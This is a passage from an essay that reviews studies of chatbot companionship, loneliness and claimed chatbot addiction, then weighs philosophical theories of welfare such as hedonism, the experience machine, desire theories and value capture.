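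Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, tested more directly whether a chatbot can outdo the natural stimulus, another person. The study compared first encounters in which the replies came from a human stranger or from an AI. In emotionally engaging exchanges, the AI's replies produced more closeness than the human's, but only when they were labeled as human. Unlike the jewel beetle, which mistakes a bottle for a mate, people usually know that they are talking to a chatbot, and in this experiment labeling the replies as AI-written was enough to remove the AI's advantage.

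The largest group in Kirk and colleagues' table, about 45 per cent of participants, also fits the story badly. They liked the chatbot more and wanted it more as the month went on, much as people do with a new friend. Novelty wears off in good friendships too, while attachment deepens. The researchers reply that friendships also bring growing mutual understanding and better health, and that they found neither. That is a fair point about the average participant, but four weeks of ten-minute conversations with a human friend might not improve anyone's health either.

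### What ordinary users do

People in these trials talked to a chatbot because researchers paid them to. Studies of people who choose to use one are closer to ordinary life, but it is harder to tell what causes what.

OpenAI and MIT ran two linked studies in 2025. In one, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, but this may be because people who were already struggling are more likely to talk to ChatGPT in this way.

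*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the other study, a randomised trial in which 981 people used different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks. They exchanged over 300,000 messages with it, or about 11 per person per day. The outcomes included loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use. Phang and colleagues call the effect of voice conversations "highly nuanced", because it varied with people's emotional state at the start and their total time using the chatbot. The researchers assigned the version at random, but not the amount of use, so a link between long use and a bad outcome is only a correlation. Someone having a lonely month, for example, may talk to a chatbot for longer.

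The same problem affects *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, a widely reported paper that *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. An earlier version (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Of these, 237 also shared their chat histories. Only 12 per cent of those surveyed gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51 per cent described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". Among those who shared their chats, 93 per cent had at least one companion-like conversation.

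People who used the app more intensively reported higher well-being overall, but people who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used it intensively or were very willing to tell it personal things. Stanford (2026) calls the link with disclosure especially striking, because people who confide in other people tend to have higher well-being. One suggested reason for the difference is that a chatbot has no personal life to share in return.

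Unhappy people may also have more to confide. All the answers come from a single survey, so they can't show whether people were less happy before they turned to a chatbot. Stanford HAI's headline, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), goes further than this evidence allows. People with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were somewhat more likely to seek companionship from the app. They also had lower well-being, as earlier research would predict, but Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that using chatbots for companionship made that link stronger or weaker.

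### Is it addiction?

Some users are sure they are addicted. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments in which people described their own addictive use of chatbots. One user kept deleting an app and downloading it again. Another cried over the time they had spent on something imaginary but kept going because it felt good, and ended up lonely again.

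Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55 per cent described preoccupation with chatbots, 32 per cent conflict with work or other activities, 23 per cent relapse after trying to cut down, 19 per cent withdrawal, and 14 per cent changes in mood. These are five of the six components in a standard model of behavioural addiction. The study's list of symptoms does not include the sixth, tolerance, which is the need for increasing use to get the same effect. A separate analysis of 318 posts by teenagers found all six, according to Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots*.

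Many of the users Shen and colleagues studied were not looking for a companion. In the largest group of entries (125), users lost themselves in fictional worlds and characters they created with the chatbot, and in 22 entries users mentioned an existing habit of excessive daydreaming. Another 86 entries involved emotional attachment to a chatbot, and 13 involved an endless pursuit of information. The researchers trace all three patterns to the "AI Genie", their term for users being able to get exactly what they want with almost no effort.

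Shen says in UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) that the paper is the first to make "a strong case for AI addiction". The paper makes a good case that some people feel unable to stop and that their lives suffer. But the researchers searched for posts about addiction and kept only those in which people said they had the problem, so a high rate of symptoms was almost guaranteed. The posts can't show how common such cases are, or whether the same people would otherwise have spent too much time on games or novels.

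The psychologists Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues are more sceptical. Their 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* examined 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots, and concluded that the studies do not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached* (Dolan, 2026) describes four parts of attachment in the strict sense: a person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, relies on them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated. Frequent use or reliance is not enough to count as addiction, which also requires signs such as losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out the rest of life, or carrying on despite real harm.

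By these standards, the month-long trial is suggestive at best. Sadness at the end of the week is a mild form of separation distress. Participants also rated their wish to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, which is close to turning to it in distress. But the researchers fixed the length of the sessions, so participants had no chance to lose control of how long they talked.

The review covers work only up to 2025 and is not presented as exhaustive. Its selection of studies had to be reconstructed because the original search records had not survived. Its conclusion is about what existing studies have shown, and most of them never tested the strict criteria, so addiction to chatbots could still exist.

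Some of the most vivid evidence on either side comes from cases where companies change or remove a companion. When the app Replika removed erotic role play, users on one forum reacted with grief, anger and a sense of loss. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, another review, compares these reactions to withdrawal but says they may not amount to a diagnosable condition. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that a newer study also found grief among some users after an update to a companion's personality. Such reactions show that the bond mattered to people, but not whether it was good for them, since people also grieve for things that did them good.

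Some apps seem designed to make users feel obligated. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on relationships, reports that some companions appear needy and dependent on the user's daily return, and that others unlock new features for people who talk to them more. The review also describes a survey of 123 Replika users, in which those who rated the relationship more highly reported more signs of dependence. However, the survey recruited them from online groups for fans of companions, and valuing a relationship would also go together with missing it in most marriages.

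### Relief from loneliness

In short experiments, a session with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, according to Moen (2026) in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, a research summary on an app maker's website. Moen also describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which people who used social chatbots more later became lonelier, and lonelier people later used chatbots more. Following people over time helps show which change came first, but something else, such as a divorce or a move to a new city, could still have caused both.

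Durham University Business School's *AI companions reduce loneliness by fostering a sense of belonging and self-esteem* summarises research with 1,447 people in Britain and the United States. Those who found their companion attentive, non-judgemental and responsive felt more accepted and more worthy of attention, and were less lonely. The summary reports associations, which don't establish the title's claim that companions reduce loneliness. People who generally feel accepted may judge a chatbot more kindly.

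The short-term relief and the lack of benefit over a month are compatible, because a conversation can make one evening better without improving the next. Much also depends on what the conversation replaces. Someone awake at three in the morning with nobody to ring loses little by talking to a chatbot, but someone who would otherwise have gone out with friends may lose a good deal. Varqa Shamsi Bahar, who led the Durham research, thinks companions are most useful for temporary loneliness, such as after a move, and should not become a long-term substitute for people.

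Kirk and colleagues' trial could easily have missed a benefit of this kind. Its participants resembled the British population, and two-thirds of them had not used AI for company or emotional support in the past year. An average effect of zero in such a group could hide a benefit to the loneliest people or harm to a few of them.

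## Would a life of engineered pleasure be a bad life?

The health scales in the companion trial did not measure enjoyment, yet some philosophers think enjoyment is all that makes a life go well. Hedonism about welfare is the view that a life goes well for a person exactly to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. If *h*(*t*) is the intensity of someone's pleasure minus that of their pain at time *t*, and they live until time *T*, their welfare is

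W = ∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt.

Hedonism about welfare holds that friendship, health and knowledge are good for people only because they bring pleasure or prevent pain. "Pleasure" here covers any experience someone enjoys for how it feels, from a hot bath to following a proof. The view doesn't imply that people always seek pleasure, or that they ought to. A hedonist can say that a bully's enjoyment is good for the bully and still condemn it.

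If hedonism is true, wireheading someone could be the best thing anyone ever did for them, provided the wire delivered enough pleasure. Many philosophers have taken this as a reason to reject hedonism.

### The electrode operator

The utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised the problem in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with Bernard Williams. He started from Olds and Milner's rats and imagined a bald man of the future with separate electrodes in his skull for the pleasures of sex, eating, drinking and so on. Automatic factories do most of the work, so the man spends his days operating the switches. Smart asked whether all our ethical planning should lead to this, and his first answer was "Surely not."

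He then questioned how much that reaction proves. He suggested that calling someone happy partly means approving of their state and being willing to share it, so people who don't want the operator's life will hesitate to call him happy, even if he is contented and enjoying himself. Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, notes that Smart later compared such worries to those that depressed John Stuart Mill, who wondered what point life would have once utilitarians had achieved all their aims.

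### The experience machine

A year after Smart, *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) described a more attractive offer. Neuropsychologists can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. You pick two years of experiences from a large library, then come out briefly to pick the next two. While you are inside, you don't know that none of it is happening. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside.

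Nozick gave three reasons to refuse the machine. People want to do certain things, not just to have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought there was no answer to whether someone who had floated in a tank for years was brave or kind. Finally, the machine limits people to a reality made by other people, with no contact with anything deeper.

He then imagined further machines to fix these faults. One would turn you into whatever kind of person you wanted to be, and another would produce the real-world results that your actions would have had. He expected people to remain dissatisfied, because they want to live their lives themselves. Kraut (2024) similarly describes people in the machine as "merely passive consumers of experience".

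Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, reconstruct the argument against hedonism in detail. In a shorter form, it runs:

1. Life in the machine would feel much better than real life.
2. Most reasonable people would still prefer real life, even if they set aside their responsibilities to others.
3. The best explanation is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of that is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.
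5. If hedonism is true, only pleasure is good for people in itself.

Therefore, hedonism is probably false.

Nozick stipulates the first premise, that the machine feels better, and the last follows from the definition of hedonism, so the dispute is about the other three. The same reasoning would count against any theory on which only experiences matter, even if it doesn't single out pleasure. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, one survey of the literature found 28 scholars who wrote that the thought experiment had refuted such theories.

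### Do people refuse because they value reality?

When the philosopher Dan Weijers put Nozick's original scenario to 79 students, only 16 per cent said they would plug in. But about a third of those who refused gave reasons that the scenario rules out, such as the machine breaking down. Their refusals are poor evidence for premise 3, that people refuse because reality matters to them.

Felipe De Brigard (2010) attacked the same premise by appealing instead to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer what one already has. He reversed Nozick's scenario. In the version that The Chronicle of Higher Education describes, a man comes to your door, tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. If people refuse Nozick's offer because they value reality, most should say yes.

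De Brigard asked groups of 24 students to imagine that the life they knew was simulated by a machine and that they could leave it for their real one, which he described differently to each group. Of those told they were really in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay in the machine, as did 50 per cent of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. He concluded that people are reluctant to abandon the life they know, whether it is real or simulated.

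The Monaco result is more informative than the prison result, since hardly anyone would move to a prison for the sake of reality. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports only that 13 per cent chose reality, which seems to be the prison figure.) But with 24 students, a result of 50 per cent is compatible with anything from about 30 to 70 per cent in a larger group. Basil Smith (2011) objected that people who unplug would also lose everyone they love. Someone who stays for that reason may be strongly attached to those people rather than biased towards the status quo.

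Weijers tried to remove status quo bias from both sides. In his scenario, a stranger named Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Boris must now choose one or the other for good. Of 82 students, 54.5 per cent said the machine would be best for him. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, breaks down the gap of about 40 points between this result and the one for Nozick's scenario. Removing irrelevant details accounts for about 16 points, asking about a stranger for 12, and dividing his past between the machine and reality for another 12. On these figures, status quo bias explains less than a third of the change.

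Weijers later put a cleaned-up version of Nozick's offer to 140 American online workers, and 42 per cent said they should accept. In another version, the participants' friends and families had all entered machines of their own and would be out of reach whether or not the participants accepted. Of the 101 people given this version, 68 per cent said they should accept.

These results weaken premise 2, that most people would refuse, but they help hedonists less than they seem to. The machine offered enhanced versions of everyone the participants loved, so a hedonist can't easily explain why it mattered so much where the real people were. Participants may have been worrying about their families despite instructions not to. If they weren't, they seem to have cared about real relationships and not just the experience of having them.

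*Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds that people already find meaning in virtual environments such as Second Life. But Second Life is full of other people, and its users know they are in a virtual world, so it lacks the features of the tank that troubled Nozick most.

Rowland (2017), however, argues in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that the survey results are compatible with hedonism being false. Someone can believe that contact with reality is good for people in itself but that pleasure matters more. That person would send Boris to the machine, where he would be much happier, and would stay in the machine to avoid prison. Majorities for the machine may therefore show only that people will give up contact with reality for enough pleasure.

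### Is refusing the machine the same as judging the life worse?

People often choose things they don't think are best for them. A woman might turn down a better job abroad to look after her father without believing that this will make her own life better. Silverstein uses the difference between what people care about and what is good for them to argue against premise 4, which treats the first as evidence of the second.

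He adds that people judge lives by several standards at once. A life in the tank might strike them as ugly or as a waste of human abilities, and either reaction could make them refuse it even if it was good for the person living it. Another philosopher, James Griffin, says he would prefer reality because it would make his life better for *him*. Silverstein doubts that anyone can separate these reactions so clearly.

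In *How to Use the Experience Machine*, Eden Lin (2015) argues that the test should compare welfare directly and not depend on what people value or whether they would plug in. Lin compares two people, A and B, whose lives feel exactly the same, though A's life is real and B's takes place in a machine. If A is better off than B, hedonism is false, because it implies that their welfare is equal. Roger Crisp, who defends hedonism, had earlier compared two such lives, one of which really included a great novel and scientific discoveries.

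In 1989, Nozick made a similar comparison without a machine. He described a man who takes pride in his art and his family but never discovers that the critics are laughing at him, his wife is having affairs and his children detest him. Few parents would wish such a life on a child, however good it felt. A writer whose chatbot praises every draft is in a similar but much milder position.

Rowland tested the idea by rewriting Boris's story so that he would be equally happy in the machine and in reality. Of 81 people, 73 said reality would be best for him. Seven of the eight who chose the machine had either ticked the wrong box or thought it would be safer or more pleasant. The survey didn't offer "it makes no difference" as an answer, but only one of the 73 said they would have chosen it.

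Weijers and Nicholls object that reality is a "freebie" in this comparison. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that only pleasure matters should still choose the real life for Boris, because he gives up nothing and there is a 1 per cent chance that reality is worth having. They point out that the same kind of comparison could be used against other theories. For example, someone who thinks that only satisfied desires matter should still prefer the happier of two lives with equally satisfied desires.

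This is a strong objection to Rowland's survey, which asked people what Boris should do. Lin's argument depends on a judgement about which life is better, and a convinced hedonist could choose reality as a precaution without judging it better. Most of Rowland's participants also said that reality mattered in itself, which doesn't sound like a precaution. But the comparison can't show how much reality is worth, since nobody has to give up anything for it. Weijers and Nicholls suggest instead asking people to rate, from 1 to 10, a very pleasant life in a machine and a slightly pleasant real one.

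### Can hedonists explain the intuition away?

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, two utilitarians who defend hedonism, think moral judgements distort the comparison between A and B. Only A helps other people, so people admire A's life more and mistake this for a judgement about welfare. That could be part of the explanation, but it doesn't account for the deceived husband, whose work and kindness to his family might benefit others as much as any other man's.

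Silverstein has a more ambitious explanation. Drawing on the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, he argues that people come to want things because those things have made them happy, and then go on wanting them for their own sake. People learn to hate being deceived because deception nearly always ends in pain, and they learn to care about things other than happiness because aiming directly at happiness tends to fail. The machine is a rare case in which deception never hurts and aiming at happiness succeeds. On this account, people recoil from it because of a habit of mind that is reliable elsewhere, much like the oystercatcher's preference for large eggs.

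Crisp similarly suggests that people may value accomplishment so highly because their distant ancestors did better in groups that praised it, and not because it is good for people apart from the enjoyment it brings.

Silverstein goes further and argues that if all desires grow out of happiness, the simplest explanation is that happiness is the only thing good in itself. Lin replies that the origin of a value doesn't show what is valuable. Even if people hold their values because those values helped their ancestors reproduce, it doesn't follow that reproduction is the only good. Lin's reply seems right, and it leaves Silverstein with the weaker claim that people's reactions to the machine are not very reliable.

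Hedonists also have a positive argument. Silverstein quotes the philosopher D. W. Haslett, who asks why something that could never affect a person's experience should make that person worse off. The deceived husband never feels the deception. Those who pity him usually defend their reaction by pointing to the case itself, which may not persuade people who don't already pity him.

The main alternative for those who do pity him is an objective-list theory of welfare, on which several things are good for a person whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. Typical lists include knowledge, friendship, achievement and pleasure. Nozick's view is close to this, since he says a connection to reality is important whether or not people desire it.

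List theories easily explain why A is better off than B, but they have trouble explaining why some things are on the list and others are not. They can also imply that a friendship benefits someone who finds it tedious and wishes it would end. Lin (2014), in *Pluralism About Well-Being*, defends a view with at least two basic goods, in which pleasure always benefits the person feeling it while it lasts. A pluralist of this kind can agree with hedonists that a pleasant life in the tank contains a lot of good.

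### The electrode is a different case

Different objections apply to Smart's electrode and Nozick's machine, though people often treat them as one example. Suppose, for simplicity, that the electrode produces a single intense pleasure.

| Objection | Experience machine | Electrode |
|---|---|---|
| No contact with reality | Applies: nearly everything the person believes about their life is false | Applies in part: the person may know exactly what is going on but attends to nothing else |
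| No achievement | The person only seems to achieve things | The person doesn't even seem to |
| No relationships | The friends are simulations | There are no friends, real or simulated |
| No variety | Doesn't apply: the experiences can be as varied as real ones | Applies: there is one sensation |

The deceived husband is a better analogy for the machine than for the electrode, which involves no deception. But the machine at least provides the experience of love and work. Someone who thinks that only experiences matter, and that a varied mental life is better than a monotonous one, could accept the machine and reject the electrode.

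Crisp illustrates the difference with a soul waiting to be born, which can choose the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who lived to 77, or that of an oyster, which feels only mild pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes. If an hour as Haydn contains 1,000 times as much pleasure as an hour as the oyster, the oyster's life contains more total pleasure once it lasts longer than 77,000 years. An electrode could provide pleasure that is intense as well as long-lasting, but no more varied than the oyster's.

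Mill answered that pleasures differ in quality. Saunders, in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, compares this to wine, where a drinker may accept less wine to get better wine without thinking that one good bottle is better than any amount of a lesser one. He argues that Mill can reply to Crisp's example in this way and remain a hedonist. Nozick had asked how much lower pleasure it would take to outweigh a higher one, and a hedonist who allows trade-offs has to address that question. The appeal to quality works better as an objection to the electrode than to the experience machine, because the machine could also supply higher pleasures, such as the experience of composing a symphony.

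One survey asked about something close to the electrode. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study by Inglis (2021), who asked participants at a Chinese university to imagine a machine that gives a constant high like that of heroin, with no virtual world, and a future in which every sentient being uses one. Only 5.3 per cent called this a good future that we should try to achieve. The question doesn't isolate how good such a life would be for the person living it, because it is partly about morality and the fate of the world, and some participants may have imagined the high as boring or squalid.

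A hedonist can consistently say that many real electrodes are bad for their users. Wanting and liking can separate, so someone may press a switch all day and get little pleasure from it, and on a hedonist view the pressing itself has no value. To make a different point, Silverstein imagines that tobacco companies add a chemical to cigarettes that leaves nearly everyone craving the next one, though nobody enjoys smoking. The smokers refuse a cure because smoking is all they want. A hedonist will say that they are badly off. Portenoy's patient, who was anxious and neglected her family, is therefore not a counterexample to hedonism. The hard case is an electrode that gives its user great pleasure for life with no distress, because a consistent hedonist has to say that this user is doing extremely well.

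### The best case for engineered bliss

Some hedonists, including Silverstein, accept that our lives would go better for us in the experience machine. Silverstein thinks it fortunate that people recoil from the machine, because the same reaction protects them in the real world. A utilitarian could agree that life would go better in the machine and still not plug in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who wanted to maximise everyone's happiness could do more good by staying outside and helping two other people plug in.

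The philosopher David Pearce, author of *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology but doesn't recommend wireheading. He argues that constant maximum pleasure would make people passive, since nothing would seem better or worse than anything else, and that people who cared only about wireheading would not raise children. He instead proposes what he calls gradients of bliss. If people's moods now range from −10 to +10, for example, genetic changes might shift the range to between +70 and +100. A burnt hand or a failed experiment would still lower someone's mood and so prompt them to do something differently, but even their worst days would feel better than anyone's best day does now.

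Pearce also points to people who are cheerful by temperament and still hold jobs, notice danger and love their families. This suggests that cheerfulness alone doesn't cut people off from the world. His proposal avoids most of the objections to the electrode and the machine, because people would keep their friends and work and still know what is going on.

Survey evidence suggests that more people would accept engineered pleasure if it were less invasive than the experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that 29 per cent of people were in favour of the machine and 53 per cent were in favour of an experience pill, which changes how someone feels but leaves their perception of the world intact.

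In his essay *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Yudkowsky recalls the futurist Gregory Stock predicting pills that would give people the joy of scientific discovery without the discovery itself. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible and said he would make sure never to take one. He wants the joy and the discovery together, and doesn't fully value either one alone. A hedonist could reply that Yudkowsky is only describing what he wants, and that wanting something doesn't make it good for him. But his position shows that someone can take pleasure very seriously and still deny that the rest of life is just a means to it.

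The same question arises for Pearce's gradients. If a friend's death lowered someone's mood from +95 to +75, they would still feel wonderful at the funeral. They might weep, cancel their plans and look after the widow, and Pearce could say that nothing important was missing. Others will think that grief has to hurt, and that a friendship is incomplete if losing the friend can't hurt.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what could still make life worth living if technology had solved every practical problem. Pleasure is the first of several layers in his answer, and he takes it more seriously than philosophers usually do. He then adds what he calls the texture of experience, so that pleasure comes with an appreciation of beauty or truth, and activities that people pursue for their own sake. A hedonist could welcome these additions for the enjoyment they bring, while an objective-list theorist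 could value them for themselves.

### Choosing without knowing which theory is true

Lin concludes that the experience machine gives some reason to reject hedonism but doesn't rule it out. A person who accepts this still has to decide what to do, and simple arithmetic can show what the decision depends on.

Suppose you give hedonism a probability *p* and otherwise believe in a list theory that includes pleasure. Let *d* be the extra pleasure that the machine offers, and let *g* be the value, measured in units of pleasure, of the real friendships, achievements and knowledge that you would lose if the list theory is right. If you go by expected welfare, you should enter the machine only if

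d > (1 − p) × g.

If the machine feels no better than real life, *d* is zero, and you should stay out unless you are certain of hedonism. This is another form of the freebie problem. If the machine offers 3 extra units and you give hedonism a 40 per cent chance, you should stay out if the real goods are worth more than 5 units. If you give hedonism a 95 per cent chance, the real goods would have to be worth more than 60 units for you to stay out.

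The thought experiments give most people a reason to think that *g* is above zero, but they don't show how large it is. People's answers about Boris suggest that for many of them it is not enormous. Someone in chronic pain or deep depression may have much more to gain from the machine and less to lose, and could reasonably enter it even if they believe that reality matters.

The electrode does worse in this calculation. A person would lose at least as many real goods, and the gain in pleasure is less certain because the usual evidence for it is that people keep pressing the button. Pearce's gradients do better because a person could gain a great deal of pleasure and keep most of what a list theory values.

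Nozick had no objection to short visits to the machine, which might be enjoyable or even teach people something. Someone who was unsure could try it for a week. They would learn how the machine feels, but not whether anything besides feeling matters. They would also need to interpret the result with care, because begging to go back would show only how much they wanted it, as B-19's protests did when Heath's session ended.

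## If a system changes a person's desires and then satisfies them, is the person better off?

A desire theory of welfare holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires are satisfied. It explains several cases that trouble hedonists. The deceived husband wants a faithful wife, not just the belief that he has one, so her affairs make his life worse even though he never finds out. People who want to write a novel don't get what they want in the experience machine. A desire theory also doesn't have to say what everyone should care about, which is convenient for a company that serves millions of people with different tastes.

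A system can make someone's desires match the world by changing either the world or the desires. If it replaces a desire that is hard to satisfy with a strong one that is easy to satisfy, a simple desire theory implies that the person is better off.

### A craving with a lifelong supply

In "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best", an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit asks you to imagine that he injects you with an addictive drug. You then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. He gives you all the drug you will ever need, so you can always satisfy it in time. The injections don't feel good or bad, and the rest of your life goes on as before.

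Parfit calls a desire theory summative if it adds up all of a person's desires, counting satisfied ones as positive and unsatisfied ones as negative, in proportion to their strength:

W = Σ sᵢ fᵢ,

where *s* is the strength of a desire and *f* is +1 if it is satisfied and −1 if it is not. Suppose that each morning's craving has a strength of 10, and that your wish not to be an addict has a strength of 2 and counts afresh every day. Over 40 years, or 14,600 days, the cravings add 146,000 and the wish subtracts 29,200. On a summative theory, Parfit has done you an enormous favour.

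He finds this implausible, and considers ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have. But someone in great pain has a strong desire for it to stop, and would prefer not to have that desire. If that desire didn't count, great pain would not be bad for anyone.

Parfit's solution is to count only global preferences, which are about a whole life or about part of one considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become an addict, and once you were one, you would prefer to stop. You form those preferences knowing that an addict wakes up with cravings every morning, so he doesn't count the cravings separately. He makes the same point with a choice between 50 superb years and an endless life that is barely worth living. If you add up satisfied desires, the endless life eventually has the higher total, but he would prefer the 50 years.

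In *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, Heathwood (2020) questions both examples. Most people would accept a life twice as long and only slightly less good at each moment, and if they keep accepting such trades, they end up with the long, drab life. He also doubts that Parfit's addict is possible, because it is hard to imagine wanting something intensely, knowing that you are getting it, still wanting it while you get it, and feeling no pleasure. If the injections are pleasant, the addict is like someone who craves a coffee every morning and always gets one, and it is not obvious what is wrong with that.

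The research on wanting and liking suggests that people can feel strongly drawn to something that gives them no pleasure. The cocaine users kept pressing one button more than the other while insisting that both were worthless. A desire theorist can reply that such a pull isn't the kind of desire that matters for welfare, because the user sees nothing good in what the button delivers. That seems a fair answer for crude cravings, but it doesn't work if a system changes what the person sees as good.

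### The Brand-New Life

Heathwood imagines a billionaire who offers you a new life in a city that doesn't appeal to you, with friends you have no wish to meet and a career that doesn't interest you. You can never go back, but you will take a "complacency pill" that gradually makes you want the new life and stop missing the old one. Your current life is decent but leaves many of your desires unsatisfied, while the new one will satisfy far more of the desires you will have once the pill has worked.

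Global preferences don't rule this out, because the pill changes them too. A desire theorist could judge the new life by your present desires. But then a person who has no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine would be better off without it, even if they would love it. The verdict would also change once you began the new life, since your new desires would then be your present ones. In a milder example, Parfit could spend the evening at a party or at home reading *King Lear*, and would be glad of his choice either way. He suggests comparing how glad he would be in each case.

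Heathwood accepts the implication that he would be better off in the Brand-New Life. He says he still wouldn't choose it, and he doesn't think refusing would be irrational, though he leaves open what would make refusing rational. The forum post *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses a similar pill and concludes that taking it could be worse for someone who would rather honour their present attachments.

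### Which desires count?

Many philosophers respond that only some desires matter for welfare. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of that person would want their actual self to want. Both tests would rule out a desire for a miracle cure that doesn't work.

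The usual counterexample to informed-desire theories comes from John Rawls. As Parfit tells it, a man knows that he could do important work in applied mathematics, but what he most wants is to count the blades of grass in various lawns. If no fact changes his mind, an informed-desire theory implies that counting grass is best for him. A thorough enough influence could give other people the same desire. Information removes desires that rest on mistakes, but a person whose tastes have changed may not be mistaken about anything. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about AI systems that aim to satisfy informed preferences. These systems could handle a user who learns something, but not one whose values really change, because the later values are no better informed than the earlier ones.

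In 1971, Harry Frankfurt drew attention to second-order desires, or desires about one's own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but wishes he didn't, while a willing addict approves of his craving. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but his idea suggests another repair, which is to count only the desires a person wants to have. The pain example refutes the simplest form of this repair. The second-order desire can also be the mistaken one, as in Heathwood's example of someone whose severe religious upbringing makes them wish they didn't enjoy innocent pleasures. And a system that could create a craving might also create approval of it, turning unwilling addicts into willing ones.

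L. W. Sumner's *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) defines well-being as authentic happiness rather than satisfied desire. On his view, people who are satisfied with their lives are well off only if they know what their lives are really like and judge them by autonomous values, which are their own and not the result of manipulation or oppressive conditioning. This standard is harder to meet through manipulation, because later approval doesn't change how a person's values arose.

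But satisfying a desire can sometimes benefit a person even if the desire was formed in a bad way. Suppose parents bullied their daughter into practising the piano, and she is now a concert pianist who loves her work. It is hard to believe that her happiness does her no good. Sumner could reply that she has since had years to question her love of music and has made it her own. That seems right, and it means that later reflection can make up for a bad start. But a thorough influence might have shaped the reflection too.

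### Sour grapes

Philosophers worried about how desires arise long before recommender systems existed. An adaptive preference is one that a person forms by adjusting to their circumstances, so satisfying it is doubtful evidence that they are better off. Jon Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter of a book first published in 1983, starts from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox thinks so only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor justification for keeping them from him, even though doing so wouldn't harm him if only satisfied wants mattered.

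LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, for Elster, this adjustment is unconscious and relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* distinguishes Elster's objection that such preferences are not autonomous from Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's worry that people who have long been deprived expect little and therefore report more contentment than their lives justify. According to *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, Sen and Nussbaum's alternative considers what people have reason to value as well as what they do value.

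Someone whose friends have all moved onto an app may stop wanting evenings out because nobody arranges them any more, much like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Someone who spends a year talking to an endlessly patient chatbot may come to expect less of other people and sincerely report not missing their company. Unlike anyone in the fable, though, a company that runs a feed can help make evenings out rarer and also profit when people stop wanting them.

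Adaptation is often a good thing. Elster opens his chapter with the Alcoholics Anonymous prayer for "the serenity to accept the things we cannot change". A woman who loses her sight and comes to love radio drama has not fooled herself. So if a preference has adapted to circumstances, that is a reason to examine it more closely, but not enough to dismiss it.

### When a score replaces a value

People's values can also narrow when nothing is out of reach. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls it value capture when someone with rich or still-developing values meets a simplified version of them in their surroundings and lets that version take over their decisions. *Value Capture* (2024) opens with two people on a long-planned European holiday who skipped the opera and cancelled dinners with a friend because they hadn't reached their Fitbit step goals. It also describes people who join Twitter to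 have fun and meet others, and end up caring more about likes and followers.

The Fitbit story is an anecdote, but Nguyen also cites better evidence, a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before a magazine began ranking the schools, applicants had to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Afterwards, most of the applicants whose online discussions were studied seemed to care directly about getting into the highest-ranked school they could. Similarly, the user who chases likes has adopted the platform's proxy as his own goal, so Goodhart's law now applies to his own life.

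Asking someone about their values may not reveal that those values have changed. Nguyen distinguishes people who describe their values differently from people who use the same words but apply them according to a metric. A woman might still say that she values friendship, and mean it, while judging each message to her friends by how many of them liked it.

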